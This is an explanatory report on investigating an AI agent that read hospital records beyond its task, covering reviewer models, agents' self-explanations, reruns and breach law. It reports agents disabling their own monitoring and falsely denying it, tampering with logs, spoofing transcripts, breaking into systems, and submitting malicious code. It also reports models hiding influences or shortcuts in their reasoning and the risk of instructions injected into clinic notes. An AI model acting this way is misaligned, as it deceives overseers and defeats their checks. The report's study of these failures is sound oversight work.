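Mohammadi's reviewer took 10.4 seconds per run on one workstation. At 46 reads per run, a million reads would take about 63 hours, though the letter agent's runs would each take more time because they are longer than those in the test. Asking the model three times and using the majority answer roughly tripled the time without a measurable gain, because most of the missed faults were missed all three times. AgentRaft's method of asking different models may help more if they make different mistakes.

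A simple program can do much of the work without a language model. When someone has listed the minimum scope beforehand, as for the letters, the program can check the reads against that list with almost no compute. A language model is more useful for tasks where nobody could write such a list.

Because the trajectory contains whatever text the agent read, an instruction planted in a clinic note could influence a language model reviewer as well as the agent. A simple matching program doesn't have this weakness. The hospital can reduce the risk by showing the reviewer only record numbers and field names, but then the reviewer can't see the mention of a relative that led the agent to the relative's record.

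## Can the agent be asked why it read a record?

A reviewer can ask an agent why it read a record and will almost always get a sensible-sounding answer. The answer is useful if the reviewer can check it against something the agent did not write, and close to worthless otherwise. In studies from 2025 and 2026, models often left out what had influenced them, and some described work they had not done. In other studies, a model's written reasoning revealed problems that its actions alone did not.

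The reviewer can decide whether opening the hospital employee's record was an over-read without asking the agent. But the log may not show why the agent opened the record, and the fix depends on the cause. A careless search calls for a better tool, while an instruction planted in a clinic note calls for a security investigation.

### Before, during and after the read

An agent can give its account at three points in a task.

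| Account | What it could show | How it could be false without intent to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| Justification written before the read | What the agent expected to need, fixed before it saw the data | The tool demands a reason, so the model supplies the usual one |
| Reasoning written during the task | Which facts and instructions the agent was working from | The model leaves out an influence, or picks the record without writing about it |
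| Answer given afterwards | Something in the trajectory that may have led to the read | The model infers a likely reason from the trajectory, as an outsider would |

An operator can get a justification for every read by adding a required "reason" field to the query tool. The order of the fields matters because each part of a language model's output depends on what came before it. If the patient number comes first, the model writes a reason to fit a patient it has already picked. Putting the reason first helps a little, though the model may have picked the patient earlier. In either order, the letter agent could enter the same reason, "needed for follow-up letter", 46 times.

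The reasoning a model writes while it works is more closely connected to its actions than an explanation it gives afterward. The model reads that reasoning as it continues, so a plan it wrote at step 3 can affect the query it makes at step 57. But it may not write down everything that affects its actions.

When an agent is asked why it read a record, it writes a new explanation after the fact. If the operator kept the full context, the model rereads the trajectory and writes an explanation that fits it. Otherwise, the model has only what the reviewer shows it. A reviewer can check how much the answer relies on information only the agent has by giving the same trajectory to a different model and asking why the agent made the read. If both models give the same reason, it may be correct, but the reviewer could have got it without asking the agent.

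PrivacyPeek, the test of over-reading, has a safe procedure for questioning the agent. After the agent had finished its task, Zhang and colleagues switched off its tools and network access, then asked about the data it still held. The question could not change their count of over-reads, because they counted only reads made during the task. A hospital that does the same should store the answer as carefully as the record, because the answer may repeat the record's contents.

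### A reason for almost any read

Language models are very good at connecting two pieces of text, such as a stated purpose and a read. The agent could claim that it opened a namesake's record to rule out a mix-up, the relative's to check for a family history of diabetes, and the employee's to confirm who should sign the letter. These reasons are all plausible, but the agent could have written them without knowing what led to the reads.

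A hospital can measure this problem the way Fabbri and LeFevre tested their explanation templates on random pairs of staff and patients. The reviewer adds invented reads to a copy of the trajectory and asks the agent to explain them. If the agent explains the invented reads as convincingly as the real ones, a convincing explanation is hardly evidence.

Bayes' rule shows by how much a convincing reason should change the reviewer's mind:

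odds that the read was proper, after hearing the reason = odds before × (share of proper reads with a convincing reason ÷ share of improper reads with one)

Suppose the agent gives a convincing reason for 98% of proper reads and 95% of improper ones. The ratio of these two rates is about 1.03. If a reviewer starts with a 50% chance that a read was proper, hearing a convincing reason raises it to about 51%.

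### Does the written reasoning show what drove the action?

One common test of a model's written reasoning checks whether it mentions a hint that changed the model's answer. In April 2025, researchers at Anthropic ran this test on two models, using questions that came with a hint about the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it changed the answer, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, according to *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame. The researchers also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints. The models often wrote false arguments for those answers instead of mentioning the hint.

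The strength of this design is that the researchers know what changed the answer, because they put it there. But both models are now old, and answering a test question differs from searching patient records.

Counting mentions may also understate how faithful the reasoning is. Exame reports that Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in July 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the mention test passed other measures of faithfulness. The letter agent might similarly write that family history could matter without mentioning the clinic note that gave it the idea, and a reviewer would still learn something true from that.

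Models can also learn to be more open about what influenced their answers. Siegel and Turpin's *Beyond the Black Box*, from the AI company Scale, describes models that had learned to give whatever answer a cue in the question favoured, such as a sentence stating that a Stanford professor believes the answer is A. The models argued for A and did not admit that they were following the cue. Models that were first taught to acknowledge such cues still learned to follow them, but they almost always admitted it. This is encouraging for an operator that can train its own agent, although the researchers knew which cues to look for, and a hospital usually won't know what influenced a needless read.

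### How training can make an account false

Google reported an accidental experiment on this in October 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The run was small and not part of any production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main passage.

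| | Result |
|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken without mention, start of training | 11.2% |
| Shortcuts taken without mention, end of training | 36.4% |
| Change in wording associated with shortcuts | Down 61% |
| Change in signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26% |

At the start, a reader of the model's reasoning would have found mentions of almost nine in ten shortcuts. By the end, that share had fallen below two in three, and the model was showing more signs of taking shortcuts. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, the share stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop.

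Nobody had instructed the model to hide anything, but the penalty made certain sentences rarer without removing the behaviour they described. Similarly, if an operator finds "I probably don't need this record" in its agent's reasoning and trains the agent not to write it, the agent may stop writing the sentence but continue the reads. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi quotes Google's statement that it avoids training directly against its monitors for this reason.

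Reasoning can also become false even when nobody penalises it. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes an attempt to reproduce earlier experiments with openly available models. The researchers added a KL penalty, a common training term that keeps a model close to its earlier version. The model learned to take shortcuts, but its reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve the problem. Perhaps the KL penalty preserved how the model wrote while the rewards changed what it did.

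### Is reasoning becoming a less reliable guide?

In early 2026, reviewers had some reason to trust models' notes. Researchers from OpenAI and several universities gave 13 models more than 13,000 tasks with instructions on how to write their reasoning, such as avoiding a certain word. Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* reports that the models followed these instructions in only 0.1% to 15.4% of cases. A model with so little control over its notes is unlikely to be tailoring them to a reviewer.

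In December, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than it had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*). AISI had warned of such a decline in May in *Loss of Oversight*, for which Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight was likely to change.

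One of the December measurements was how much a model can work out without writing anything down. GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems this way that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The hardest problems earlier models could solve this way would take the student about 6 minutes. Newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when the researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

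Deciding to open one more record probably takes much less thought than solving a 40-minute mathematics problem, so a reviewer should expect some reads to leave no trace in the agent's reasoning. The reviewer should not treat a missing trace as evidence of innocence or concealment.

OpenAI researchers also found that newer models solve more problems without writing out their steps, according to a November 2026 study reported by the Russian business magazine Инк. But they caution that a model's control over its reasoning doesn't prove an intent to deceive. In some of their tests, models with more control were no better at getting past monitors. They also found that a smaller model with long reasoning can sometimes match a larger model with short reasoning. The smaller model is easier to check but needs more computing power, so an operator may have to pay more for a useful account of the agent's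 reasoning.

### What agents answer when someone asks afterwards

There is less research on explanations given after the event, but one result from Anthropic is particularly clear. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1, the method taught in school. It would be odd to call this a lie, because the model had learned how people explain addition separately from how to add.

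What a model says about right and wrong can also differ from what it does. Zhang and colleagues point to earlier research in which models' answers to privacy questions poorly predicted their behaviour as agents. A more serious example comes from AISI's own testing, during which Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project in July 2026. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) cites the incident as evidence that agents do not always behave as intended. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how AISI later replayed the scenario. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, yet when the researchers asked it separately, it often answered that attacking would be harmful.

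Agents also sometimes get basic facts wrong. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI thought the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a case of this kind, in which a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and switched off security alerts.

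A reviewer can catch a false denial by checking the log, provided the agent can't edit it. That condition matters because, according to Infobae, OpenAI's audits have also found models that fabricated records without telling the user. Even a true explanation may not justify what the agent did. In the Slack case, the agent could have accurately said that it was following the user's instruction, but nobody had given it permission to silence the alerts.

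### People get it wrong too

Human staff can't reliably report their own motives either. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but they said they chose by quality, and none mentioned position. A nurse may also lie, and the British government stopped requiring police to type a reason partly because people who misuse data rarely admit it.

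Still, a hospital can hold a nurse to her answer in ways that it can't hold an agent. She risks losing her job if she lies. An interviewer can also check her answer with her colleagues and confront her with any contradiction, and she will remember what she first said. If a reviewer tells an agent that its reason is wrong, the agent may apologise and offer another equally fluent reason, but this doesn't amount to a confession.

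One advantage of questioning an agent is that the reviewer can return it to the same saved point and ask the same question 40 times, and it won't remember its earlier answers. If the answers conflict, some must be wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, since the model may make the same mistake every time.

### Is an agent's account worthless?

The case for ignoring the agent's account altogether is strong. The agent is the system under review, it can produce an account for any read, and unlike an employee, it can't lose its job for giving a false one. A reviewer can compare reads with the minimum scope without hearing the agent's reasons, and hearing them may make the review worse.

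One of AISI's tests supports that last point. According to Exame, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed a simulated security exercise in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. The reviewer missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. A reviewer that accepts plausible excuses would produce this pattern, but the figures come without the number of cases or an explanation, and two models from the same family may share blind spots.

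Some misbehaviour, however, is hard to recognise without the reasoning. In *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, an advanced model's reasoning revealed that the model was gaming its task of repairing a small code repository. Exame also mentions research presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in which the reasoning helped monitors find problems that they missed when they saw only the actions. Thezvi reports that Google considers monitoring its models' reasoning one of its most effective techniques. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers from many organisations, recommends such monitoring alongside other methods, but warns that it misses some misbehaviour and may not remain useful.

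The two sides disagree less than it seems, because they have different uses in mind. An agent's account does almost nothing to excuse a read, but it can help the reviewer a lot as a lead, because it may name a document or an instruction to look up. Suppose true reasons pass a certain check 90% of the time and false ones pass 10% of the time. A reason that had a 50% chance of being true then has a 90% chance once it passes, which is a far larger change than a convincing manner produces.

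The reviewer should probably judge the read from the log and record a verdict before reading the agent's account of it. The reviewer can then use the account to add suspicions or explain a cause, but not to withdraw a flag. An admission should get more weight than an excuse, but the reviewer should check it too, since a model may agree with an accusation just because the question implied it.

### Three tests, and the employee's record

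Suppose the reviewer asks the letter agent why it read the employee's record. The agent answers that the next patient's booking named the employee as the person to contact about results, so it opened the record to find a telephone number for the letter. The reviewer had searched the appointments and found no link between the employee and any patient, but can now check that booking.

The reviewer compares the agent's reason with the log, checking what the agent had received before the read. If the booking doesn't name the employee, the reason fails. If the booking names the employee in a comments box that no explanation template searches, the order of events fits the agent's account, but two other details don't: the agent requested all 64 fields when it needed one telephone number, and the finished letter contains no telephone number.

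This test alone is too easy to pass, because the agent could see the trajectory when it wrote its answer and could choose a detail that fits. The FBI analyst's reason for searching for campaign donors also matched a few of the names.

The reviewer can test the agent's stated reason by setting aside what the agent did and working out which records that reason would have led it to open. Suppose 12 of the 40 bookings name a member of staff as the contact, and none gives a telephone number. If the agent opened records to find contact numbers, it should have opened about 12 of them. It opened only one, so something must set that booking apart.

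When the reviewer compares the 12 bookings, only this one has a patient number after the contact's name. The employee was once a patient at the hospital, and a clerk had typed in the number by mistake. This suggests a different reason for the read, that the agent looks up any patient number it comes across. If so, the log should show exactly one staff record, and it does.

**Does the read disappear when the stated reason is removed?** To check this, the reviewer removes the reason the agent gave and reruns the task. This reverses the hint experiment, in which researchers added an influence and looked for it in the account. The next table shows invented results from reruns in a test system.

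| Booking comment in the rerun | Runs in which the agent opened the employee's record |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 31 of 40 |
| Contact's telephone number added, so there is nothing to look up | 29 of 40 |
| Patient number deleted | 1 of 40 |

If the agent had been reading records to get a telephone number, supplying one should have stopped most of the reads. Doing so made almost no difference, but deleting the patient number stopped nearly all of them. The agent's stated reason was therefore probably false, although it referred to the right line of the booking list.

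The result would be much less clear if the agent rarely repeated the read. For example, if it opened the record in three of the unchanged runs and in one run without the patient number, the difference could easily be chance. The agent may also behave differently if it recognises the test system. In a November 2026 study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen that Infobae describes, six OpenAI models wrote that someone was evaluating them in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one safety test, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% in comparable real use. The models respected warnings 10 to 37 percentage points less often in the test than in real use.

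The same study has a result in favour of written reasoning. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. The researchers presumably knew of these guesses only from what the models wrote, so the written reasoning did contain information about what the models would do.

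For the letter agent, the hospital can remove patient numbers from the comments box and limit the query tool to patients on the booking list. Reading the employee's record was still an over-read, because the agent needed nothing from it for the letter.

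## How is a flagged read investigated when there is no person to interview?

An investigator has to rely on saved evidence and repeated runs of the task. Rerunning the task with one possible cause removed can show whether that cause made the read more likely. It can't always show why the agent made the read on that occasion, so some investigations end with "cannot be determined".

### The usual steps for an employee

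Suppose a nurse has opened her neighbour's record. Procedures differ between hospitals, but an investigation usually goes roughly like this.

1. Secure the log. The privacy office copies the relevant entries before anyone tells the nurse about the flag.

2. Check for a work reason. The investigator looks for an appointment or a referral, and asks the ward manager whether the nurse was covering for someone.

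3. Interview the nurse. She explains why she opened the record and whether she told anyone what she saw.

4. Decide. The hospital weighs her answer against the log and its own policy.

5. Sanction. HIPAA requires US hospitals to have sanctions for staff who break privacy rules, and to apply them. They range from a warning to dismissal.

6. Notify. If the read counts as a breach, the hospital tells the neighbour and, where the law requires it, the regulator.

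Even a mild warning seems to work very well on people. In *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*, Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022) followed 444 employees of a large academic medical centre who had opened records without permission between January and July 2018. About half received an email on the night of the access saying that the hospital had identified them as opening a record without a known work-related purpose, and that this was a privacy violation. The hospital postponed all disciplinary action until the trial ended.

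| | Warned | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 219 | 225 |
| Employees who did it again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Further improper accesses | 4 | 326 |
| Average accesses per employee, including the first | 1.02 | 2.45 |

The trial covered one hospital, and Culbertson worked for Protenus, which sells software that monitors access to patient records. The paper calls the trial nonrandomised, although it describes choosing the warned employees at random. Still, these weaknesses are unlikely to explain a gap between 2% and 40%.

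Of the 326 repeat violations in the unwarned group, 313 involved the same patient as the employee's first violation. An explanation template that accepts any earlier access to a patient's record by the same reader would have cleared all 313.

### Why a warning doesn't carry over to an agent

The email worked on people who could remember it the next day and had jobs to protect. The letter agent has no job, and it doesn't remember earlier runs unless the operator gives it a memory. If the hospital runs 20 copies, a warning typed into one conversation doesn't reach the other 19.

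The operator can add the warning to the agent's standing instructions, for example "do not open staff records". This changes the agent's design, and the operator has to measure whether it works. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, a privacy instruction eliminated less than half of the over-reading. Retraining the model is closer to a sanction, but a hospital that rents its model usually can't retrain it. Training can also backfire. At Google, a misplaced penalty reduced how many of its shortcuts a model mentioned, but not how many it took.

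A fast response matters for agents too. Jiang and colleagues found that 27% of repeats among the unwarned employees came within ten days of the first access. An agent with a nightly task can repeat a fault within 24 hours and affect different patients each time. The operator should restrict the tool or pause the task as soon as the flag looks serious, before the investigation finishes.

### The steps for an agent

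| For an employee | For an agent |
|---|---|
| Secure the log | Save the trajectory, the instructions, the model version and the data as they stood |
| Check for a work reason | Compare the read with the task and its minimum scope |
| Interview the employee | Interview the people around the agent, and rerun the task |
| Decide | Decide separately about the read, its cause and who answers for it |
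| Sanction | Correct the scope, the tool, the instruction or the model |
| Notify | Notify, under the same laws |

A rerun needs everything the model received, so the investigator has to save more than the log. If the clerk who typed the employee's patient number into a booking comment corrects it the next morning, a rerun on the live booking list will probably not reproduce the read. The investigator needs a copy of the list as it stood at the time, along with the agent's instructions, tool descriptions and settings, which can change just as easily. If the model is rented, its provider may also retire the version the agent used, so the investigator should start the reruns soon.

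Next, the investigator uses the task number to trace the task to the nurse, who can explain what she meant and say whether she sent the agent anything else. The clerk can explain the patient number, and the developer of the query tool can explain why it accepts patients who aren't on the booking list. All three are worth interviewing, although none of them can say why the agent opened the record.

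The trajectory may not settle that either. Nian and colleagues point out that a trace records what each step did but not what it relied on. The agent had read hundreds of lines of text before it opened the employee's record, and any of them could have influenced that read. The investigator has to list the possible causes and test them.

| Possible cause | What to look for | What to change in the rerun |
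|---|---|---|
| Vague instruction | A reasonable reader could think the request covers the read | Name the patients and fields explicitly |
| Broad tool | The tool returns more than the agent requested, or accepts any patient number | Restrict the tool |
| Injected text | Something the agent read earlier told it to open the record | Delete that text |
| Search error | The query contains a surname or a mistyped number | Correct the query |
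| Data left over from another task | The record number appears in the agent's memory but nowhere in this task | Clear the memory |
| The model's own tendency | The read persists after every other change | Use a different model |

Leftover data can cause problems even when there is no attacker. Nian and colleagues cite research on agents that serve several users from one shared store, where material from one user's work can end up in another user's work.

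The investigator should change one thing at a time. If the hospital rewrites the instruction, restricts the tool and updates the model together, the read may stop, but nobody will know which change stopped it. Restricting the tool also hides the cause, because the agent may keep requesting the record without getting it. The investigator should therefore count attempts as well as completed reads.

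The earlier reruns, also invented, showed that deleting the patient number stopped nearly all the reads. The next table adds three more changes.

| One change | Runs in which the agent tried to open the employee's record |
|---|---|
| None | 31 of 40 |
| Patient number deleted from the comment | 1 of 40 |
| Request limited to booked patients and two named fields | 12 of 40 |
| Tool restricted to the booking list | 30 of 40, all refused |
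| Different model | 3 of 40 |

The stray number, the loose request and the model's tendency to look up numbers all made an attempt at this read more likely, and the broad tool let it succeed. The hospital can correct more than one of these, so there is little point in arguing over which was the real cause.

Reruns also can't show whether the number was mistyped or planted, because either would have the same effect on the agent. To find out, the investigator needs to check the booking system's log for who entered the comment and talk to the clerk.

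### How many reruns are enough?

One successful rerun is weak evidence that a correction worked. In the table, the agent did not read the employee's record in 9 of the 40 unchanged runs, so a correction that did nothing would have passed a single rerun almost a quarter of the time. If the fault appeared in only 5% of runs, a useless correction would pass 95% of the time.

If the agent makes the read in a share p of runs, the chance that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of p or more with 95% confidence, that chance must be at most 5%:

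n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p), or roughly 3 ÷ p when p is small

| Rate to rule out | Clean reruns needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Suppose the letter agent runs on 250 clinic days a year, and the hospital wants to show that the agent would open a stranger's record less than once a year on average. The hospital must show that the rate is below 1 in 250, or 0.4%, which takes 748 clean reruns. At four minutes each, the reruns take about 50 hours, or less if several run at once. That is reasonable for a serious case but excessive if the agent only read a postcode it didn't need.

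The investigator should set the number of reruns in advance, because someone who keeps adding runs until the result looks good is likely to overstate it. Ruling out a 5% rate of bad runs takes 59 runs if the plan allows no bad runs, and 93 if it allows one.

The calculation also applies only to the conditions tested in the reruns. Seven hundred clean runs on one booking list are weak evidence about how the agent would handle a list with some other kind of stray text, so the hospital should use many different lists.

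Sometimes rerunning the unchanged task never reproduces the read. The original read may have been rare, since its true rate could still be as high as 7% after 40 reruns without it. The investigator may also have failed to save something that mattered. In either case, the investigator has no reproduced read to compare with the changed runs, and the cause remains unknown.

### When part of the log is missing

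Investigators sometimes have only the text that the agents produced. Nian and colleagues report experiments with implicit execution tracing, a method for this situation. A language model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) from a range of likely candidates, and the method shifts those choices slightly in a pattern that depends on a secret key. Someone with the right records can later look for the patterns and work out which agent wrote which passage.

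The experiments used groups of four to six agents arranged in a chain, a star or a tree. The method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens to the correct agent, and the passages it recovered overlapped the true ones by 81% to 84%. It also recovered most of the order in which one agent's text followed another's.

In a harder test, the researchers removed all agent identifiers. Attribution scores fell to between 21.5% and 24.5%, compared with at most 4.2% for other methods. Random guessing among four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time, so this result is unimpressive unless the score measures something stricter than whether a single guess is right. It may well do so, since the other methods scored far below chance.

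The method has limited use for reviewing reads. If the letter agent had asked a second agent for a patient's history, the method might show that the second agent wrote the reply, but not which records it opened. The operator must also have installed the method before the run. Nian and colleagues say it can't check policies or repair altered records, and they don't regard it as a substitute for good logging. A hospital that has lost its agent's log would do better to start with the database's own log.

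### Three investigations from 2026

The best-documented investigations of agents in 2026 concern intrusions, in which agents entered systems they had no permission to use. It is much less serious for an agent to use a valid login to read more data than its purpose requires, but many of the problems with evidence are the same.

#### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI gave an unreleased model a research question about public spending on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. The model gained non-public access to a statistics service run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026).

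Published sources give conflicting dates for the incident. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) gives only the month of the access. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) has a fuller timeline from documents the Australian government tabled in parliament.

| Event | Date in eastern Australia | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| The model enters the portal | 19 June | 0 |
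| OpenAI has documented the incident internally | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 83 |
| The agency's security staff see the email | 11 September | 84 |
| The agency confirms the weakness | 15 September | 88 |

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the access to 18 June and the discovery to 11 August. The access happened between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in Australia, which was still 18 June in the United States, and the same time difference probably explains the discovery date. The widely reported delay of 84 days runs from the American date of the access to the Australian date of the email, but using the same time zone for both dates gives 83 days.

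OpenAI found the access when it reviewed old runs after another incident in July. Services Australia, which held the data, had not noticed it. The prime minister said an investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). When an agent reads another organisation's data, that organisation may depend on the operator to review the agent's trajectories and report the findings.

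OpenAI then took 29 days to send the email. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". The email was still inaccurate. It said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but the company's 28 September statement said the model had retrieved some. The email also went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later.

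OpenAI's chief strategy officer told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). That seems right for hospitals too. An early notice can state which facts the hospital has established and which it is still checking.

#### METR and the Hugging Face incident

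In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI invited METR, a research nonprofit, to investigate how the agents had behaved. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

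noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that investigators had six days at OpenAI to examine more than 70,000 messages exchanged by about 1,200 agents. They judged it "completely infeasible" to analyse the material by hand. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis, although it was one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators did not notice the model lying in its analysis, but they were not confident that they would have detected it.

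According to noze, 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood contractor, adds in a summary that the agents had tried to tamper with logs. Investigators therefore need a copy of the log that the agents can't reach. A hospital can check 46 reads by hand, but for a much larger case it should use a model from a different developer and have people check a random sample of the model's findings.

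OpenAI also set the dates of the incident, 7 to 13 July. An investigator who can't look outside such a period may miss how a problem began. For the letter agent, the investigator should be free to open earlier runs, even if the complaint concerns only one run.

Even so, the investigation changed the explanation. According to The Decoder, OpenAI first reported that its agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test. METR concluded that their main aim was to understand how the test was scored. This affects the remedy, because hiding the solutions would not have stopped agents that were looking for the scoring method. METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally through independent researchers.

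#### The UK institute's replay

The UK's AI Security Institute used the same kind of rerun to investigate Claude Mythos 5's attack on a real software project. Telling the model that the target was real did not lower the attack rate, which is evidence against the explanation that the model had simply mistaken the target for part of a simulation.

Interviewing the model could not have replaced the replay, because its separate answers about whether attacking was harmful were misleading about how it behaved.

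The institute was investigating a test it had run itself, which probably made access easier but also gave it an interest in the result. A hospital has the same conflict if the team that built the letter agent investigates the agent's reads. The team will have to help with the reruns, but the privacy office should decide which causes to test and how many runs to make.

### Who answers for the read?

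The hospital answers to the employee whose record the agent opened, because blaming the agent would leave the employee with nobody to complain to. If an outside company runs the agent for the hospital, both HIPAA and the GDPR require that company to report a breach to the hospital, but the hospital keeps its own duties. Inside the hospital, the nurse is responsible for what she asked, and the data team is responsible for the access it gave the agent.

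In the Medicare case, the model accessed the data without breaking any current law, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The government has since accepted 18 recommendations from a rapid review, including deadlines for reporting harms caused by AI. The review also suggested a new offence for companies that develop a harmful model and fail to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. These proposals mainly target AI developers, so they might not cover a hospital that only uses an agent.

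### When is it a notifiable breach?

Under HIPAA, an access that the Privacy Rule doesn't permit counts as a breach unless the hospital can show a low probability that it compromised the information. The hospital must consider at least four factors: how sensitive and identifiable the information was, who received it, whether anyone acquired or viewed it, and how far the hospital has reduced the risk. If there was a breach, the hospital must tell affected patients without unreasonable delay and no later than 60 days after discovering it.

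The rule has an exception for unintentional, good-faith access by a member of the workforce, or by another person acting under the hospital's authority, if the access was within the scope of that authority and led to no further improper use. The exception refers to people, so it is unclear whether it covers an agent. Even if it does, it would be a weak defence for opening the employee's record, because nobody had authorised the agent to open staff members' records.

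The ten full-record reads are less clear-cut. The US health department has said that using more than the minimum necessary information may qualify as a breach, so the hospital should assess these reads too. The agent had a reason to open these patients' records, and the risk is probably low if the extra fields were not shared further.

Under the GDPR, a breach of security that leads to unauthorised access to personal data is a personal data breach. An organisation must notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of one, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. It must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. OpenAI's 29 days would have met HIPAA's outer limit but far exceeded the GDPR's, though neither law governed that notice. Seventy-two hours may be too short to finish hundreds of reruns, so a hospital should not wait to settle the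 cause before deciding whether to notify.

### The verdict on the employee's record

According to Nian and colleagues, a defensible verdict has five parts: the action, its context, whether it complied, who was responsible, and how far the evidence can be trusted. Here is that verdict for the employee's record. Each finding comes with an example of a gap that would have prevented it.

| Part | Finding | What would have left it undetermined |
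|---|---|---|
| Action | The agent opened the record and received all 64 fields | A log without field names |
| Context | The patient number stood in a booking comment that the agent had just read | No saved copy of the booking list |
| Compliance | Violation: the employee was not a booked patient, and no letter needed the record | No purpose written down before the run |
| Responsibility | The hospital, through the nurse's task and the team that set up the tool | A login shared by several programs |
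| Integrity | The database's own log shows the same read | Only a log that the agent could edit |

The patient number probably triggered the read in the original run, but nobody can confirm this. The agent tried to open the record in 77.5% of the unchanged runs and in 2.5% of the runs without the number. These rates imply that about 97% of the attempts in the unchanged runs would not have happened without the number, since (77.5 − 2.5) ÷ 77.5 = 0.97. The 2.5% rate is based on one attempt in 40 runs, which can't rule out a true rate of 11%. That rate would lower the share to about 85%.

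The hospital cannot determine what the agent was going to use the record for. The reruns did not support the agent's explanation that it needed a telephone number, and the log contains no better one. The read is a violation whatever its purpose, but the hospital should record that purpose as an open question instead of choosing the most plausible motive.

If the letter agent had shared a login with the nightly backup and the hospital had lost the agent's own log, the correct verdict on compliance would have been "cannot be determined". The read might have been made by the backup, which is supposed to copy every record, and so might have been proper.

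That verdict doesn't clear the hospital. If an improper access happened, HIPAA puts the burden on the hospital to show that it was not a breach, and missing logs make that hard. It is safer for the hospital to tell the employee what it knows.

In the original case, the hospital may be able to show that the risk was low if the record's contents appear in no letter or message and the hospital has deleted the agent's copies. It should probably tell the employee anyway, because the investigators, who may be the employee's colleagues, have also seen at least part of the record.

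The hospital can then write the two laboratory values and the 40 patients into the task's scope, restrict the query tool to that scope, tell the agent to ignore patient numbers in comments, or change the model. It should restrict the tool first, because a restriction in ordinary software makes the read impossible if it works, and a few tests with booked and unbooked patients may be enough to check it. A new instruction or model only makes the read less likely, and the hospital needs hundreds of reruns to measure how much less likely.

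Deleting the clerk's stray number fixes only one booking. OpenAI extended its review back to November 2025 to look for other breaches. The hospital should similarly search the comments in earlier booking lists for patient numbers and check whether the agent opened those patients' records. Each read it finds will need its own verdict.
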